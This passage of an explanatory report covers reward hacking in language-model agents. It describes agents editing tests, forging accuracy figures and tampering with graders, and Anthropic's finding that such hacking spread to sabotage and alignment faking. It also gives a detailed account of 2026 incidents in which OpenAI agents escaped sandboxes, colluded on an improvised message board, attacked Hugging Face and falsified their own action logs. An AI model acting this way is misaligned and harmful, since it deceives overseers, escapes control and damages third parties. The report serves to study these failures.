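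This objection applies more to present methods than to Silver and Sutton's prediction. Yue and colleagues themselves name better exploration and agents that interact over many turns as promising ways past the limit. The Manufactoria experiment shows that a model can improve well beyond its starting point when a program can easily score partial progress. The same method failed on harder puzzles, so such a score may not be enough.

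### Which claim the evidence supports for agents

The best-supported effect of reinforcement learning on agents is that it makes existing behaviour more frequent. It can also teach them to combine skills, most reliably when they practise complete tasks, although most of the careful experiments on this come from mathematics and programming. The best evidence that it can teach a wholly new skill comes from a set of artificial puzzles with a finely graded reward. No experiment described here shows an agent learning a wholly new skill on real websites.

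The distinction between frequent and new behaviour also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a plan takes 20 steps and the base model has a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each step. It completes the plan about once in a million runs, so 2,048 attempts would have a 0.2% chance of including a success. If training raises the chance at each step to 95%, the agent completes the plan in 36% of runs. The completed plan would seem new to anyone who had tested the base model, even though that model already made each correct choice half the time.

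## Why do agents learn to earn reward in unintended ways?

Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that earns reward more frequent, whether or not the designer wanted it. In the final chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto warn that agents can find unexpected ways to make the environment deliver reward, some of them undesirable or even dangerous. Designers specify what they want only indirectly, through reward, so they cannot know how closely the agent will do what they want until learning is complete.

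Designers often find a reward by trial and error. They train an agent, compare its behaviour with what they wanted, and adjust the reward if it has learned the wrong thing. This works only if someone notices the problem. An unexpected result may also be welcome, because agents sometimes find a better solution than the designer had in mind. Sutton and Barto consider careful reward design essential when an agent acts in the real world and people cannot check its actions first or easily interrupt it.

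An agent can learn to earn a high score without doing what its designers intended if the score doesn't match their goal. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a bonus for reaching subgoals, which changed the best policy from racing to circling.

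### How a shortcut takes over

A language-model agent can learn a shortcut in the same way. If the grader for the train-ticket task checks only the booking records, an agent that alters those records earns the same reward as one that buys the ticket, and each round of training makes the shortcut more common.

The speed of this process depends on how well honest attempts do. Let $q_0$ be the share of attempts that use the shortcut at first, $s$ the shortcut's success rate, and $h$ the success rate of honest attempts. If each round of training reweights runs by their return, the share $q_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

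$$\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{s}{h}\right)^k$$

Suppose an agent starts with the shortcut in 1% of attempts and it always works. The shortcut takes 44 rounds of training to reach half of all attempts if honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, but only three rounds if they succeed 20% of the time. Real updates are smaller, and honest attempts usually improve during training, so these numbers only illustrate why shortcuts spread faster on hard tasks.

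Tasks that cannot be solved as set are the extreme case, because $h=0$ and every rewarded run is a shortcut. An agent that correctly reports the problem gets the same reward of 0 as one that gives up. Some training programs discard groups of attempts with identical rewards, but this does not help. It removes an impossible task while every attempt fails but keeps it as soon as one attempt cheats successfully, so the task contributes to training only when it teaches the agent to cheat.

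*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests agents on programming problems altered so that the unit tests contradict the written description. An agent can therefore pass only by violating the description. Agents did this in ways ranging from editing the tests to redefining what a comparison such as "equals" does.

A better grader leaves fewer shortcuts, but any imperfect grader still leaves some. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose a grader accepts any Leeds–York ticket, even one for Saturday, which is the wrong day. One policy buys the right ticket half the time and otherwise fails, so it scores 0.5 by both the grader's standard and the customer's. Another buys the right ticket 40% of the time and a Saturday ticket 40% of the time, so it scores 0.8 by the grader's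 standard but only 0.4 by the customer's.

Across all possible policies, including random ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently can avoid this problem only if one of them is constant. For a limited set of policies, useful pairs that avoid the problem can exist. The result doesn't establish whether training will find a harmful policy.

### Longer tasks and more tools

A chatbot can influence its grader only through its answer, but an agent with a command line may also be able to read the grader's files, change its code or forge the results it checks. Longer tasks involve more files and intermediate results, each of which may offer another shortcut.

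In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with data files, server logs and slow programs. Each task could be solved honestly. Automatic rules flagged a run if the agent read hidden answers, tampered with the scoring or skipped required work. The share of flagged runs ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, with later tasks needing the results of earlier ones. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, then jumped at five and levelled off. The fifth task was the first that the agent couldn't check for itself, because the grader used hidden data, so the jump may reflect the hidden check more than the length of the chain.

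Harder versions of the tasks kept the same shortcuts but raised the median number of tool calls for an honest solution from 12 to 23. Hacking became more common in all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's increase could be chance on its own, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be. This pattern fits the formula above, in which a shortcut spreads faster when honest attempts succeed less often, though the test measured finished models and not their training.

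The benchmark also offers some evidence that reinforcement learning is a cause of hacking. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining. V3 was then trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning and hacked in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model and hacked in 13.9%. The difference appeared in all four task families. However, the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

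### Shortcuts that need preparation

Some hacks require only one decision. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It listed the folder, found a file that contained the answers, and copied them. This took two tool calls, compared with about eight for an honest solution.

Other hacks depend on something the agent does earlier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a machine-learning model in five stages and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never opened the model file. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. Thaman calls this sequence manipulation, a category that includes forged results and skipped stages. Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the hacks, while leaked answers made up 24%.

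A hack that needs preparation is harder for an agent to find by chance, because no single step earns reward on its own. An agent that can reason about the grader does not have to find it by chance. Once a run succeeds, an outcome reward reinforces the preparation along with the final step.

Preparation is also harder to notice, because reading a checking program is often sensible and someone who reviews each action separately may see nothing wrong until the forged report appears. MONA is a proposed training method meant to prevent such plans by not rewarding an action for what it makes possible later.

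### What METR found in 2025

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measured how often o3 cheated in its tests (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies at least 30%. In one RE-Bench task, the model eventually cheated in every run.

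In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Its code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a function that the scoring program needed for accurate timing, so o3's program appeared to run almost instantly.

METR suggests several reasons for the difference between the two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have drawn the model's attention to it. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software.

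o3 often seemed able to identify its own cheating. When METR showed it its plan for the graphics-chip task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks, it reliably defended what it had done.

Instructions did little to stop o3 from hacking. METR added different instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When METR wrote in the task description that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that this scenario was somewhat contrived, so o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

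The true rates may be higher. METR compared two ways of finding candidates for manual review on the same runs of an older model. Both found the same two hacks, but one method missed two others and the second missed one. METR notes that models receive no reward during its tests. Their cheating is evidence of habits learned in training, but it doesn't show whether they seek reward itself.

### Newer rates

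*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on building models to predict values in a data table. The agents could repeatedly check their score on a public test set. The researchers then measured the same score on hidden data, where a shortcut that worked on the public set no longer did.

In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of learning the general pattern. In a second, each public test case had near-copies in the training data with exactly the same value. The third task contained only random noise, so the right conclusion was that nothing could be predicted.

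Two language models judged whether each run's final solution depended on a shortcut. On average, they judged that it did in 57.1% of runs. Half the runs included a rule against using leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts. The table shows the percentage of runs with reward hacking.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
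| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's low hacking rate is partly misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. It hacked in 46.8% of the rest. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not reduce hacking, which occurred in 56.3% of runs with the request and 55.6% without it.

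In the first column, agents that looked up a user's earlier values may simply have been following instructions, since they were told to improve the public score and the lookup does improve it. The second column is better evidence because the rule excludes this explanation, and the average there is still above half. Another judge then examined the runs that both original judges had called hacks, and found that six of the seven agents had each named the shortcut or questioned their method in at least 88% of their runs.

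Hacking was most common in the task with repeated users (82.5%) and least common in the task with random data (16.3%). In the other two tasks, agents could use a shortcut in the data to get a high score.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in 30 programming projects, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features but not tests of those features working together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Ordinary bugs may explain some of this gap, since an agent can fail to make features work together without trying to exploit the tests.

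These benchmarks do not give a single hacking rate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Thaman's standard tasks, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 76.1% on BaitBench. Thaman counted actions such as reading answer files and forging results, whereas Prasad and colleagues counted solutions that exploited patterns in data the agent was allowed to use.

### When reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

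Most of this cheating does little harm by itself. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether it can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of several ways to cheat on programming tests, either by training it further on invented documents that described these hacks or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the hacks worked there.

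One hack made a program exit with a success code before the tests had run. Another returned an object that tested as equal to anything it was compared with. A third changed the testing software to report every test as passed.

Misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intended values, rose sharply at about the time the model learned to use these hacks. In tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, the model reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share its developers' values while privately reasoning otherwise. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Training had not directly rewarded any of this behaviour.

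Ordinary safety training, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback with chat-style prompts, only partly fixed the problem. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better, and so did preventing the model from reward hacking in the first place.

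One remedy was to tell the model in its training prompts that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment in other tests fell by 75% to 90%. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits this technique, called inoculation prompting, to 2025 work by Wichers and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues.

The researchers think pretraining links cheating with other bad behaviour. If a model cheats when it understands that it should not, training strengthens a rule-breaking character that also lies and sabotages. If the prompt permits the cheating, the same actions no longer imply a bad character. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the prompt ties the unwanted behaviour to an unusual situation, so that behaviour has less influence on what the model does in ordinary use.

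In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained two small models on simple arithmetic puzzles with an instruction about a loophole, and the models used the loophole at rates near 100%. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the hacking almost disappeared. They did not test whether other prompts could bring it back. A model that has learned to cheat when it has permission might also cheat when a user's instructions only sound permissive.

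### Does the result hold for other models?

Anthropic's set-up made hacking more likely than it would be in normal training. The model learned about the hacks in advance, and the researchers picked tasks where the hacks worked. The invented documents may also have taught the model to treat different hacks as a single kind of bad behaviour. Still, real pretraining data contains plenty of discussion of reward hacking, so a future model could learn the same things without anyone planning it.

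Attempts to reproduce the result with openly available models have found weaker effects. One attempt closely followed Anthropic's method, using programming-contest problems and models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks, all the models learned to use them. Some also became more misaligned, but in the clearest cases their misalignment rate averaged only about 4% to 6% and varied a lot between tests. In the version with invented documents, the documents alone made two of the models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model.

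Another attempt left out the documents and let two large open models discover hacks in varied programming tasks. They learned many different hacks and used some in new environments. But reinforcement learning barely changed their results on Anthropic's tests of misalignment. Broader misconduct did not emerge even when the training prompt strongly prohibited hacking and the reward still favoured it. The models also often failed to look for shortcuts in unfamiliar tasks, which suggests they had learned a collection of tricks more than a general drive for reward.

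Experiments with supervised fine-tuning have also had mixed results. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating. The models then cheated in new ways, and some became more broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 invented programming answers that cheated on unit tests. The fine-tuned model showed no misalignment on their main test, but a version of o3-mini that had learned reward hacking sabotaged oversight more often.

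Reward hacking can therefore spread to serious misconduct, but it does not always. The experiments differ in their models, documents, tasks and training methods, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters most.

### The right reward and the wrong aim

An agent can learn the wrong thing even when the grader makes no mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a similar maze experiment, an agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

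This is called goal misgeneralisation: the agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but its aim does not. In training, aiming for the coin and aiming for the end led to the same actions and earned the same reward, so the updates could not reinforce one aim over the other.

The ticket agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose every training website lists the cheapest train first. An agent that compares prices and one that always clicks the first result would both succeed. On a site that lists the earliest train first, the second agent would fill in the form and pay without difficulty, but it might buy an expensive ticket. The grader would correctly give this purchase a 0, whereas in reward hacking it would give the wrong ticket a 1. Training on websites with different sorting orders could correct the agent's aim, but only if the developer thought to vary the order.

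Sutton and Barto give a biological example of a substitute aim. Animals cannot directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved to like certain tastes instead. These preferences worked well in the environments where the animals evolved, but can be harmful in others.

Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, while its behaviour fits some other goal. In one of their examples, which *Institutional AI* (2026) also describes, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed the partner despite negative rewards.

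This distinction affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its environment. A better model helps if the agent fails because it predicts badly, but if the agent has the wrong aim, better predictions may only make it more effective at pursuing that aim.

It is hard to prove that an agent has learned a wrong goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that experiments show what an agent does but cannot yet establish that it has a goal. The agent in the coin game may have learned to move right without representing the end of the level as something to reach. In realistic tasks, a wrong aim may also make the agent fail in ways that look like a lack of skill. The clearest demonstrations come from small games such as the coin game, where researchers can move the coin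 and watch where the agent goes.

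## What have agents trained this way done on real networks?

Most experiments on reward hacking run on the researchers' own machines, where a cheating agent can do little harm beyond making its score invalid. In 2026, several AI developers found that their agents had acted on other people's computers without permission. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and the company later searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour.

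### The July test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI system can exploit software flaws. Each task names one flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access but could install software from a shared package server. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to measure everything the models could do.

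Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had got out onto the internet broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets that appeared related to such tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

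Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised on the package server. About 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

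### What the agents were after

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to make a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate.

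The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version checked only the flag. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face although they already had the right answer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the runs that Wijk and colleagues examined, the record showed a command that the agent had not run, or a false result. All the cases they found were small tests. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic grader, not people. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising that reasoning.

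This bears on whether agents trained by reward come to pursue reward for its own sake. These agents reasoned about their scores at length and kept working for them after they had the flag. By Turner's definition, however, a reward optimizer prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they never faced that choice.

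Some agents risked their own scores by volunteering for experiments that might ruin their runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to do this unless it thought its run was already lost. Some agents did think their runs were lost, and those recruiting for the experiments used this as an argument for volunteering.

Agents also adopted one another's aims. Of the 533 agents on the board before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one called the activity malicious and refused. OpenAI describes another that stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

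### What training had rewarded

Agents had started improvising like this during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files stored online, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but it left a file behind. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing database file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes.

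OpenAI gives two examples in which training rewarded an agent for going outside its task. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the original, asked itself whether this was allowed and decided, "We just need solve. Fine." It then copied the library and received a high reward.

In the other case, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set the post's time to noon on 22 April 2025. The site's interface had no function for this. The agent searched the surrounding system, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward. The final state matched the instructions exactly, so a grader that checked only that state would have found nothing wrong.

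An algorithm that compares attempts at the same task could strengthen such behaviour quickly. Suppose eight agents attempt the post and only one gets round the interface. Under GRPO, that agent's actions have an advantage of $\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$, while the other seven agents' actions have an advantage of −0.38. One of those seven may have correctly reported that the site could not set the time.

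To see how common this had become, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the reasoning and actions recorded in millions of runs. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed parts of their environment outside the task more and more often. They did this most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Agents that succeeded this way received positive reward, which reinforced the probing.

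The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same during the run, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents carried this over from other training, in which they had a tool for working together and did better when they used it. Agents without the tool sometimes left notes in shared storage as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes and realised they could use the same storage to collaborate.

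The events in July also suggest that the tendency was in the model's weights. OpenAI had rebuilt the package server after an outage, which erased the old message board and closed the known routes. So the agents that set up a new board on 8 July couldn't simply have followed the old notes. They used a different method, and they ran on the model that had been in training while the first board and the route to the internet were working.

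This evidence does not show how much training contributed. Agents also become more capable during a training run, so they may probe more successfully for that reason alone. OpenAI has not described a comparison run without the faulty tasks, and a capable model might have invented the second message board without having seen the first. OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing may have contributed, but it thinks reinforcement during training probably made the idea of using the package server as a message board more obvious to the agents.

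No outsider has confirmed the training findings either. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR has separately called for investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as each of the other 700:

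$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

This is the clearest numerical pattern in either investigation. It shows which agents looked for another way, but not why they did so instead of giving up.

An unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If that applies to the whole set, at least 269 tasks have no legitimate solution, yet OpenAI's models had failed on only 198. Either the estimate is too high for the version OpenAI used, or the models reached some of the "correct" answers by unintended methods, which a grader that checked only the flag would have accepted.

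Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI reports that they tried methods further out of bounds as they continued. But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to find the board. If each stretch of work had a constant 2% chance of finding it, 18% of agents would find it in 10 stretches and 64% in 50. Part of the increase may therefore come from the length of the runs rather than from agents becoming more willing to go out of bounds.

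### Containment and missing safeguards

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating through the package server, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents brought the server down on 4 July. Staff then found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the managers who handled this incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

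Weak containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face better than it explains why they tried. The agent that tried to get online on 8 May did so even though the sandbox was strong enough to stop it.

During training, a leaky sandbox can also make later escape attempts more likely, because an escape that helps complete the task earns reward. A server flaw that OpenAI fixed in July could already have affected the weights of a model trained in May and June.

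Missing safeguards may explain why so many agents continued. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production prompt and software could cut this rate to less than 1% of the rate with the research set-up. For example, if 10% of runs compromised such systems with the research set-up, fewer than 0.1% would do so with the production set-up. (OpenAI's report attributes the production set-up to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, its coding agent, in another.)

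A result this large suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on what agents are told and how they run. In METR's 2025 tests of o3, by contrast, an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. The instructions in the July test told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail, but many agents treated this as a description of the grader and looked for ways round it. The production prompt for Codex tells agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which may be harder to read as a rule about scoring.

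Even a hundredfold reduction may not prevent an incident when agents can share what they find. If it applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, up to seven would remain. That could be enough, since one agent set up the main message board and one found the login details that others then used. But there would be fewer agents on the board to recruit, so the risk might still fall a great deal. OpenAI hasn't reported a test of a large group that would show how much.

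### Other incidents in training and testing

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's paper on an agent called ROME, reports an earlier case that arose during training. A firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an outside attacker, then matched the alarms to particular runs of their own agent. ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for either. ROME's behavior is harder to explain by a reward for finishing tasks, because mining cryptocurrency does not help an agent repair software.

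On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that had occurred during evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations because the tests were misconfigured.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also saw GPT-5.6 Sol go beyond its task during an evaluation in 2026. According to OpenAI, the model was trying to complete an exercise on a simulated network when it registered accounts with outside services, reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public, and tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The last attempt failed, and OpenAI found no evidence that it affected anyone. AISI considered the actions unsanctioned.

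The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during a training run. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that, although OpenAI detected this within minutes, the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in.

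OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July attack. In September it paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press connected this second pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that Bonta puts it at only five days. They seem to count from different dates, since OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, five days after the incident.

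During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have had no contact with. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws and found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors detecting it. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

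The number of smaller cases is still uncertain. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. OpenAI said that in some cases it had given models internet access without the right restrictions. It still regarded the attack on Hugging Face as the most serious incident it had found.

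The better-documented incidents all happened in training or evaluation, not in ordinary customer use. That fits OpenAI's claim that its production safeguards help, but it is weak evidence for it. Developers give agents unusually hard tasks and long runs in training and testing, and they can search their own records more thoroughly than their customers' records.

### How far each explanation goes

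Agents at OpenAI had already gone outside their tasks during ordinary training in May, including on a spreadsheet task, so switching off safeguards for a hacking test cannot be the whole explanation. Impossible tasks explain well which agents joined the board in July, but they did not make those agents cheat, because a model that had learned to stop and report the problem could have received the same tasks and done no harm.

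Weak containment contributed, almost by definition, to every case where an agent reached an outside system, so it does little to explain why some agents tried to get out and others did not.

The best available explanation for that tendency, at least in the research model, is that training rewarded it. OpenAI had earlier found the same kinds of behaviour, found that training had rewarded some of them, and seen them become more frequent or more serious. About 5% of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was not unique to the research model. But people outside OpenAI don't know how many agents of each kind it launched, so they can't tell which model was more likely to join.

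In principle, OpenAI could separate these causes by giving the same tasks, with the same prompts and sandbox, to versions of the research model saved at different points in training. If later versions went outside their tasks more often, training would be the likely cause. If the earliest version did so just as often, the tasks and set-up would matter more.

### Disputes over OpenAI's account

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them, but its critics see a pattern. On 16 November, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had told investigators it lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. Bonta also alleges that agents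 reached Australian government websites and, according to Infobae, a foreign government's databases containing health information.

The suit challenges OpenAI's conduct more than its explanation of the agents' behaviour. Bonta argues that the company continued the test even though it knew from the June alert that agents were looking for weaknesses. OpenAI's report confirms the alert and the decision to continue, and the company acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

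Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the charge of systematic neglect. OpenAI said it had investigated the attack in detail, published a technical report and strengthened its monitoring. It also argued that all large AI developers face such risks and that the suit singles out one company. The incidents at Anthropic and Alibaba give that argument some support, but they are not evidence of whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

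OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that members of their team had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

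On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to saved versions of models, training data and records of staff interventions in training. One claim it will test is that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

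## What changes when an agent learns and acts on websites that others run?

A web agent reaches other people's computers as soon as it opens a page, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents reached them by getting out of a test.

Sutton and Barto end their textbook by asking how an agent can learn enough from real experience while keeping the probability of harm to its surroundings, to other agents and to itself acceptably low. A simulator lets an agent explore without damaging anything, and it supplies more experience at a lower cost. But simulators are often too inaccurate for the resulting policy to work well and safely in the world, especially where the environment depends on how people behave, as in transport. The agent then needs real experience, and it can do harm while it is still learning.

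One proposal is to borrow from control engineering, where designers of adaptive controllers model the system, test it at length and prove that the controller stays stable under stated assumptions. But nobody has equations for a railway's website like those an engineer can write for an aircraft.

### Harm while learning

Because an agent has to explore, it will occasionally click a button that makes a purchase. Yang and colleagues' agent practiced on live websites for about 54,000 runs. If an agent with that much practice made an unwanted purchase once in 10,000 runs, it would make about five. To keep the chance of any unwanted purchase below 1% over the same number of runs, the rate would have to be under one in 5.4 million. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 16 million test runs without an unwanted purchase.

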